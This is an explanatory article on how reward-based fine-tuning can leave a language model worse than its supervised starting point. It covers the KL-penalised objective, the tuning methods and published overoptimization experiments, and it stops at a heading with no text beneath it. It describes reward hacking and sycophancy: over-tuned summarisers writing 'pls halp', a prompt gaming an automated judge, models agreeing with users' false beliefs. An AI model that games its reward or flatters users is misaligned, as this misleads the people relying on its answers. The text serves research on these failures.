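# When reward-based fine-tuning makes a language model worse than its supervised starting point, and how to choose which one to deploy

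## The supervised model, the tuned model and the reward

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it first to predict large amounts of existing text, then on example answers, and finally to produce answers that score well on some reward. The last stage usually makes the model more useful. But the reward only approximates what the developer wants, and if it systematically favours the wrong thing, the model can end up worse than it was before that stage even as its score keeps rising. The developer then has at least two models to choose from, one from before the reward stage and one from after it.

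The *supervised model* has been trained on example answers, and the *tuned model* is the same model after further training on a reward or on preference data. The *reward signal* scores outputs during tuning. It can be a learned reward model, labels from people who compare answers, ratings from users, or a written rule. *True quality* is what the deployer wants from the outputs. Nobody can measure it directly at the scale that training needs, so developers use a reward signal that approximates it.

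### The training sequence

In pre-training, the model learns to predict each token in a huge text corpus from the tokens before it. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but very little tendency to answer questions. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because capturing the statistics of text is a different goal from doing what a user asks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the raw pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later training stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

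Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good answers to prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

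Developers then need a reward signal. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training treats the first answer's number minus the second's as the log odds that a person would prefer the first. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%.

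In the tuning stage, the model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This stage uses no human labels, so any mistake in the reward model directly affects the update. It takes little compute compared with pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues report that their largest tuned model took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 4.9 for the supervised model and 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

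In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and one post shows how the stages differ. A 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is nervous about his first ever date, a cycle ride to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. A raw pre-trained model would tend to continue the post, so the researchers prompted such models with example summaries. The supervised model, trained on summaries by Reddit users, wrote that the poster was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days before, and asked what to bring and do. Labellers then compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. The model tuned with this reward model wrote a summary that adds that this is a first date, that the pair will cycle and that the poster is nervous and excited. It leaves out how recently they met and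 ends with "Thanks!". The researchers chose this example because it is short, so it illustrates the stages but proves nothing about them.

Current pipelines have more parts. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert lists supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker decides whether an answer is right, for example in maths. Developers also combine reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rating ChatGPT's answers on criteria including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and notes that the relative weights of these criteria shape the model's behaviour.

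All of these signals make errors. A reward signal is *biased* when its errors consistently favour some feature, such as length, flattery or caution. Ouyang and colleagues suspected such a bias in their own data, because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility and the tuned model hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

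### The objective and the KL term

Most tuning methods pursue some version of the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the tuned model $\pi$ writes to it, $r$ the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the supervised model, and $\beta$ a coefficient that the developer sets. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the supervised one. To compute it, one takes answers from the tuned model, divides each answer's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the supervised model, and averages the natural logarithm of that ratio, which gives a value in nats. At zero, the two models behave identically. At 5 nats, the tuned model's answers are typically about 150 times more probable under the tuned model than under the supervised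 model.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, add that it helps preserve abilities the model gained in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

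The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal tuned model is the supervised model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose the supervised model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal tuned model gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 22,000 times as often. The penalty limits how much the probabilities change, but the reward alone determines which answers become more likely, whether or not they are actually better.

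### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

The InstructGPT and Reddit work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value model, estimates what score to expect. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers that score above the estimate and lowers it for the rest. PPO clips each update, which removes any incentive to move a probability more than a set proportion away from its value in the model that produced the latest samples (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Many small updates can still take the model far from the supervised model, so the KL penalty applies to the total distance between them.

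Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the paper's experiments), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four passes a check and the other three fail, the passing answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The KL penalty is added directly to the loss. In the iterative version, the developers reset the reference model to the current model at the start of each round, so a small penalty no longer implies closeness to the supervised model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a form of GRPO with pass/fail rewards from a verifier and a KL coefficient that may be zero. When it is zero, nothing in the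 objective ties the model to its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. Developers take pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better, and adjust the language model so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, usually with the supervised model as the reference. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO pursues the same objective as above, with the reward implicit in the ratio between the two models' probabilities. For DPO, a biased reward signal means biased preference data. If labellers tended to pick the longer answer regardless of content, training cannot separate length from quality, and developers have no reward model to test for the bias.

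Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. The developer samples *n* answers from a model, scores them all and keeps the top one. With *n* = 1 this is just the original model, and a larger *n* increases the reward but also the drift and the computation per answer. Researchers often give the drift as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.8 nats at *n* = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true drift never exceeds 0.69 nats but the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The bound is close to the true drift when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the *n* samples.

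### Which "base" model

Writers use "base" for several different models, so a claim that tuning made a model "worse than base" depends on which one the writer means.

The word often refers to the raw pre-trained model, as it does for OpenAI and for Razin and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned models scored lower than raw GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called the loss an "alignment tax". Supervised fine-tuning could have caused part of that loss, so the comparison does not by itself show that the reward stage left the model worse than the supervised model.

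Elsewhere "base" means the supervised model, as in Rafailov and colleagues' phrase "base reference policy". For a biased reward, comparing the tuned model with the supervised model usually matters most, because it isolates the effect of the reward stage.

Teams with a live product often compare a new model with the previous release instead of the supervised model. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become sycophantic, it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that had also been through reward-based tuning. Comparing two such releases can show that an update was a mistake, but not whether the reward stage as a whole still improves on the supervised model. To find that out, the team has to keep the supervised model and test it too.

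### What "worse" can mean

In the simplest sense, a model is worse if its true quality is lower on average over the prompts it will receive in deployment. Developers often estimate this with a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to the other's.

A model can also get worse on one group of prompts while its average improves. In InstructGPT's reward-model data, 2.6% of prompts were questions to be answered from a supplied text, and 46% were open-ended generation. With that mix, a 20-point fall in win rate on the supplied-text questions would lower the overall win rate by about half a point, and a modest gain on generation would offset it.

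Serious failures, such as harmful advice or invented facts, may become more frequent even as typical answers improve. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers flag about a dozen such problems separately from the overall 1-to-7 quality rating. Most of the flags came up too rarely to show statistically significant differences between models, so finding no difference was only weak evidence that the models failed equally often. Failure rates and preferences can also rank models in opposite orders. On a test built to provoke toxic text, the supervised model was the least toxic of their models and also the one labellers liked least, possibly because it wrote very short or broken replies.

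### Why developers tune at all

Supervised training has limits that more of it does not easily fix. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it penalises a made-up fact no more than a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to copy weak demonstrations along with good ones. A reward applies to the whole answer and can mark some answers as bad. Rafailov and colleagues also note that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert one.

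The gains can be large. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model about 73% of the time. In mathematics, where answers are easier to check, *DeepSeekMath* reports that tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition-level problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The paper also reports that the model improved on every benchmark outside its tuning data.

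An older result did much to establish reward-based tuning. In the 2020 Reddit study, labellers preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Both figures are measured against the human references, so they do not give the win rate of one model over the other. The tuned models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap for the 6.7-billion-parameter pair. Collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the supervised models was too expensive, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the extra human effort and how much from the reward. The tuned models still look clearly better after allowing for these differences, although the same study found that tuning hard enough against an earlier reward model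 eventually made the summaries worse.

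## How a biased reward can push a model below its starting point

Reward-based tuning can lower true quality even when the algorithm works as intended. It makes high-scoring answers more common, including any that are poor. Whether average quality falls depends on which answers the supervised model gives, what rewards they receive and how good they are.

### The reweighting formula and the covariance condition

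The earlier formula for the ideal tuned model is easier to work with if λ stands for 1/β, so that a larger λ means harder tuning:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At λ = 0 this is the supervised model. As λ grows, the model concentrates on the answers with the highest reward.

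Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer and $Q(\lambda)$ the model's mean quality on a prompt. By the formula,

$$Q(\lambda)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big[q\,e^{\lambda r}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big]}$$

and the quotient rule then gives the rate at which quality changes:

$$\frac{dQ}{d\lambda}=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q\,r]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,r)$$

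The subscript λ means the average is over answers from the current model, not the supervised one. More tuning raises quality when the current model's higher-scoring answers tend to be its better ones, and lowers quality when they tend to be its worse ones.

The same calculation for the mean reward gives the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The mean reward therefore rises or stays flat even if quality falls, so a developer can conclude from a rise only that the optimiser is working.

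If reward and quality have a negative covariance in the supervised model, quality falls from the first step. If the covariance starts positive and later turns negative, quality rises and then falls. Neither can happen with a perfect reward, because the covariance is then the variance of quality, which is never negative. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves the stronger result that a perfect reward never lowers the share of answers above any given quality threshold.

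For the total change since the start, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact expression:

$$Q(\lambda)-Q(0)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big(q,\;e^{\lambda r}\big)}{Z_\lambda}$$

The break-even point is where this covariance returns to zero. At large λ, the exponential puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring answers, so a few of them can determine the covariance's sign, even if the supervised model almost never gives them.

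All of this applies to one prompt at a time, and the effect on the whole model is the average over prompts. A reward model might give high scores to every answer on easy prompts and low scores to every answer on hard ones. Its scores would correlate with quality across a dataset, but that correlation would not help tuning, because tuning only moves probability between answers to the same prompt.

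### A three-answer example

In Gans's example, a supervised model can give a good, fair or poor answer to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score that strongly favours the poor answer.

| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the supervised model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

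The poor answer has the highest reward, by 0.02, even though the reward correlates strongly with quality (0.88) on the supervised model's own answers. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following.

| λ | Good | Fair | Poor | Mean reward | Mean quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 10 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
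| 28.6 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0.622 | 0.840 | 0.73 |
| 120.9 | 68.6% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 0.626 | 0.743 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| no limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Early tuning mostly replaces fair answers with good ones, which the reward correctly scores higher. By λ = 28.6, where quality peaks, the fair answer has almost disappeared. Further tuning mainly replaces the good answer with the poor one, because the reward wrongly scores the poor one higher. Quality is back at its starting level by λ = 120.9, while the mean reward rises throughout. Most of the reward gain comes before the quality peak. Between the peak and λ = 120.9, the mean reward rises by only 0.007, so quality can fall a long way while the reward curve looks nearly flat.

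The values of λ look large only because the rewards are close together. If every reward were ten times as large, the break-even λ would be 12.

The result also depends on how much weight the reward gives to true quality. When that weight is below about 34%, the covariance is negative at the start and quality falls immediately. Between 34% and about 61.5%, quality rises and then falls. Above 61.5%, the good answer has the highest reward and quality never falls. Gans's choice of 60% is just below that threshold, so slightly more weight on quality would prevent the later fall.

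Best-of-n reaches break-even quickly on the same three answers. It uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it returns the poor answer whenever that answer is among the samples, even though its reward is only 0.02 higher. Mean quality peaks at 0.844 with 4 samples and drops below the supervised model's level at 19. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-n makes a property more common when the property correlates positively with the answer's reward percentile raised to the power *n* − 1.

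### Which reward errors do harm

An error that adds the same amount to every answer's reward is harmless. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that such a reward is numerically wrong but ranks answers exactly as true quality does. The constant cancels in the formula because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for all answers to one prompt.

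Random error in the reward makes fine-tuning less efficient but does not by itself make the model worse than its starting point. Suppose the reward is quality plus an error that is independent of quality among the supervised model's answers. The error then multiplies the numerator and denominator of $Q(\lambda)$ by the same factor, which cancels if it is finite. At a given λ, the noisy reward therefore produces the same mean quality as a perfect one. But the model drifts further from the supervised model, because it also moves towards answers that the error happens to favour. If quality and error are both normally distributed with equal spread, a developer who stops at a fixed KL divergence still gets about 71% of the quality gain that a perfect reward would give.

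Reversals come from error that is tied to some feature of the answers. Suppose the reward is true quality plus $b$ times a feature $f$, such as length or flattery. The covariance then splits into two terms:

$$\frac{dQ}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(q)+b\,\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,f)$$

The variance term measures the benefit of choosing better answers over worse ones, and it shrinks once the model has dropped most of its bad answers. The bias term measures the effect of the bias, and it turns negative when answers with more of the feature are worse. A bias towards length may do no harm at first, if the supervised model's longer answers are also more complete, but do harm once the extra length is padding. In Gans's example, after allowing for the 60/40 weights, the variance term falls from +0.0147 at the start to +0.0100 at the peak, while the bias term goes from −0.0050 to −0.0100.

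If the feature has nothing to do with quality, training can raise the reward through it without making answers better or worse. Wahi reports a similar case in a production system whose developers optimised a prompt rather than the model's weights. One revision of the prompt included vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the stated reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at finding defects did not change.

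Sycophancy is a clear example of a feature that tuning can amplify. Shapira and colleagues study when tuning makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Weak tuning does so when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Under the formula, tuning then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5λ). A supervised model that agrees 20% of the time would agree 40% of the time at λ = 2 and 97% at λ = 10. One that agrees 1% of the time would reach only 2.7% at λ = 2, but 60% at λ = 10. A model that rarely agrees with the false belief before tuning is therefore partly protected, but strong tuning can still make it agree most of the time.

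When the model is tuned hard (large λ), the average reward gap between correcting and agreeing answers is no longer a reliable guide. Correcting answers may score higher on average while a few agreeing answers score extremely well, and those few then have the most influence on the tuned model. A developer who compares only mean scores could conclude that the reward gives honest answers higher scores and still end up with a more sycophantic model. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the people who label the preference data, because tuning can amplify a bias already in the reward but cannot create one. In their computational experiments, gaps in favour of agreement were common.

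### Errors with heavy tails

The argument about random error depends on extreme errors being rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are not. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. In the paper, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

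If the reward has such a heavy tail, a model can get a very high average reward while staying close to the supervised model, just by giving extremely overrated answers slightly more often. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Raising the frequency of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 2 points to the mean reward and only about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence from the supervised model. With an exponential tail, raising that frequency to one in a thousand adds about 1 point and 0.99 nats, because those answers were so much rarer to begin with. A KL penalty therefore hardly constrains the model when the tail is heavy, but it does control the model when the tail is exponential.

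Kwa and colleagues prove that, when high rewards come from heavy-tailed error, there are tuned models whose reward grows without limit while their quality approaches a level no higher than the starting model's. Tuning can therefore fail to improve quality without necessarily reducing it. Quality falls below the starting point only if there is also some trade-off, such as overrated answers being worse than ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues consider such a trade-off plausible under extreme optimisation but do not prove that it occurs. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then quality grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

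They then measured the tails of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did an OpenAssistant reward model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrates. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would have drifted by about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. Heavy tails were therefore probably not a problem for these two models, and a reward with fixed limits, such as a pass/fail check, cannot have them. But they add that independence does not appear to hold in practice, so error tied to features is the more likely cause of a reversal.

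### What shapes the quality curve can take

As tuning pressure increases, quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives these four patterns for best-of-n and similar methods. In its analysis, the pattern depends on how quality changes with reward at the two ends of the reward range. If quality increases with reward among the lowest-scoring answers but decreases among the highest-scoring ones, the model improves and then declines.

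They also state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If Gans's example had a fourth answer with reward 0.70 and quality 1.0, which the supervised model gave once in a trillion times, mean quality would rise to 0.862, fall to about 0.43 and then climb towards 1. The claim does hold when the average quality of answers with a given reward rises and then falls as that reward increases, as it does for the original three answers. The recovery in the four-answer case needs more than 20 nats of drift, so few developers would ever see one like it, but finding a single peak does not prove that there are no others.

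An experiment in the same paper used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a reward that matched true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher reward meant lower quality. Even when only the top 5% were affected, best-of-n eventually made the answers worse. From about 50 samples onwards, a gentler rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

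### A definition of reward hacking and a lower bound

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for language models is the supervised model. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with true reward across the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has lower true reward than the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average vehicle speed. Among normal drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. When self-driving cars are optimised for speed, they block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely but the cars behind them never get on.

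By this definition, a tuned model that is past its peak but still better than the supervised model has not hacked its reward. The definition works for choosing between the two models, but a team that wants the best checkpoint also needs to find the peak.

They also prove a lower bound on the change in true quality. For a single prompt it reads

$$\frac{\Delta q}{\sigma_q}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

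Here Δ*q* and Δ*r* are the changes in mean quality and mean reward, σ*q* and σ*r* are the standard deviations of quality and reward under the supervised model, and ρ is the correlation between quality and reward. The χ² divergence is another measure of drift. It is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of how many times more likely each has become, minus 1. Any gain in reward comes partly from quality and partly from error in the reward. The amount of error and the distance the model has moved limit how much the error can contribute, so any gain beyond that limit must come from better quality.

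In Gans's example at λ = 10, the bound guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.056, and the actual gain is 0.081. At break-even, the bound is zero. To use the bound, a developer has to know ρ, which requires trustworthy quality scores for a sample of the supervised model's answers. If the bound is negative, the model may or may not have become worse.

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, whereas χ² grows with the ratio itself. The χ² penalty is therefore much larger for answers that the supervised model almost never gave. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tuned against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. On the larger one, the supervised model scored 16.37, and the model tuned without a penalty scored 9.16. Tuning with the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty 16.94, so having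 a well-chosen penalty mattered far more than which of the two it was. These scores are medians of five runs, and the gap between the two penalties is smaller than the spread among the KL runs.

Even a small change from the supervised model can make it worse. Wahi notes that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the starting point, while a large change can go in a direction where the reward is accurate. In Gans's model, quality falls back to its starting level at a KL divergence of only 1.1 nats. Curves of quality against KL divergence fitted to real training runs therefore apply to a particular reward and model, and don't give a safe distance for others.

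### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the endpoint of ideal training. Shapira and colleagues say that PPO approximates this endpoint when training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. Many runs stop well before convergence.

Some reward-based fine-tuning has no KL penalty. The objective's optimum is then the highest-scoring answer, and how close the model gets depends on when the developer stops training. Resetting the reference model between rounds, as in iterative GRPO, has a related effect because, if the reward stays the same, five rounds at λ = 29 add up to one round at λ = 145. In Gans's example, λ = 29 is close to the best setting for a single round, but five rounds would bring quality to about 0.69, below the supervised model's 0.743. Updating the reward model between rounds, as in DeepSeekMath, could make the result better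 or worse.

The route that training takes also differs. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest setting, where answers share no features, each answer has a logit $z(y)$, a number that the model converts into a probability, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d z(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

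where $\bar r$ is the current mean reward. The push on an answer is proportional to its current probability, so rare answers grow slowly even when their reward is high. In the ideal formula, the poor answer in Gans's example gains on the good one from the start. Under this rule the initial push on the good answer is about 19 times as strong, and the poor answer at first loses ground to it. The reversal would come later than the formula predicts.

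Shang and colleagues use this to work out which reward errors matter. An error is usually benign if the answer's reward is still below the model's initial average, since training makes that answer less likely anyway. Overrating a very improbable answer is also benign, at least for a while. Their guarantee requires the answer's initial probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so it offers little assurance for long runs.

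Some reward errors even help training. Suppose a model gives a worthless answer 50% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If training uses these rewards, the initial push towards the mediocre answer is 16 times as strong as the push towards the excellent one, and the model can get stuck on mediocre answers for a very long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the excellent answer gets the strongest push from the start. The paper concludes that, in tasks with checkable answers, partial credit can slow learning when the model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

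This result concerns the speed of training, so it does not contradict the covariance condition. But it shows that counting a reward model's mistakes is a poor way to predict the effect of tuning. The theory assumes one prompt, a simple linear model and exact gradients. In real language models, answers share features, so rewarding one long answer makes other long answers more likely. A bias towards a common feature, such as length, is therefore probably more dangerous than a single overrated answer that the model almost never gives.

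Despite these differences, the formula has passed at least one demanding test, although in robotics. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, used PPO to tune robot policies against reward models that score camera images. According to the formula, a mistake should become more common if it scores higher than the behaviour it would replace. Before training on a block-stacking task, they used this rule to predict that the robot would stack the wrong object more often in only one of three arrangements. The rate of this mistake rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

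In a drawer-opening task from the same paper, training with a learned reward raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised its rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged, so the learned reward was responsible for the increase. The learned reward separated successes from failures well overall, but barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures. A team that tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

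## Experiments that compared tuned models with their starting point

Several experiments have shown quality rising and then falling during reward-based tuning, but fewer have shown a model ending up worse than it started. A team choosing between the tuned and supervised models needs the second kind of evidence, because a tuned model can lose half its gain and still be better than the supervised one. How useful an experiment is for this choice therefore depends largely on what its judge compared the tuned model with.

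### Over-tuned summaries of Reddit posts

In an early example, the 2020 summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to tune models against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, some lightly and some very heavily. Labellers compared each model's summaries with those Reddit users had written. Light tuning improved the summaries. With heavier tuning, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

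The paper prints eight summaries from a model about 250 nats away from the supervised one. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Six of the eight summaries use "stubbornly", all eight contain a triple question mark, and seven end with a plea for help, usually spelled "pls halp". The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

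The pleas for help probably reflect a quirk of the reward model. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end about 66% of the time, compared with only about 25% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version. Most posts in the dataset concern relationships, and many do ask for advice, so the smaller model may have learned that a good summary ends with a question.

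The paper concludes that heavy tuning made the summaries worse, but doesn't claim that they became worse than the supervised model's. The samples make it hard to believe that anyone would have preferred them, but the labellers compared them with the human references rather than with the supervised model's summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues tuned their final 6.7-billion-parameter model against a later reward model, and it ended about 14 nats from the supervised model. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top overall mark, 7 out of 7, compared with 20% of the supervised model's. Broadly the same method therefore produced a clear improvement at 14 nats and near-gibberish at 250, although the two runs used different reward models.

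Even at 14 nats, the larger reward model predicted labellers' preferences less accurately. It agreed with labellers on about 70% of pairs of summaries written by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and on 62% of pairs written by the tuned one. Agreement between labellers also fell, from 71% to 60%, so some of the drop was because the tuned model's summaries were harder to tell apart.

### A synthetic substitute for human judges

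Tracing a whole curve with human labels is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" model, whose scores they treated as the truth, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter supervised model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the gold score along the way.

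The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no random mistakes. Any error in a proxy came from its limited size or data. Even so, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, so a reward can evidently become biased even when the labelling is unbiased.

As explained earlier, independent, normally distributed error in the proxies could not have made the gold score fall, so some of the error must have been of another kind. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that tuning pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data, where the proxy may, for example, keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. In other experiments with the same setup, they had seen tuned models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

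They set the supervised model's average gold score to zero and wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas then fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Under reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for every size of proxy, but $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, so quality peaked later and higher with larger proxies. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

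A 6-billion-parameter supervised model gained less from tuning than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A strong supervised model therefore has less to gain from tuning and can't move further from its starting point before its gold score falls. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance from the supervised model was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

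They report that the gold score fell from its peak, but not that it dropped below zero, the supervised model's level. Laidlaw and colleagues did compare tuned models with the supervised model in the experiment described earlier, which also used a larger reward model as the ground truth. Their model tuned without a penalty ended up well below its starting point.

The gold model is itself only a learned approximation of what people want. In one of the paper's examples, best-of-n with a small proxy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap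 between labels and what people want, so real tuning has a source of error that their curves don't include.

### Deriving the break-even point

The two formulas estimate how far past the peak a model can go before it is no better than the supervised model.

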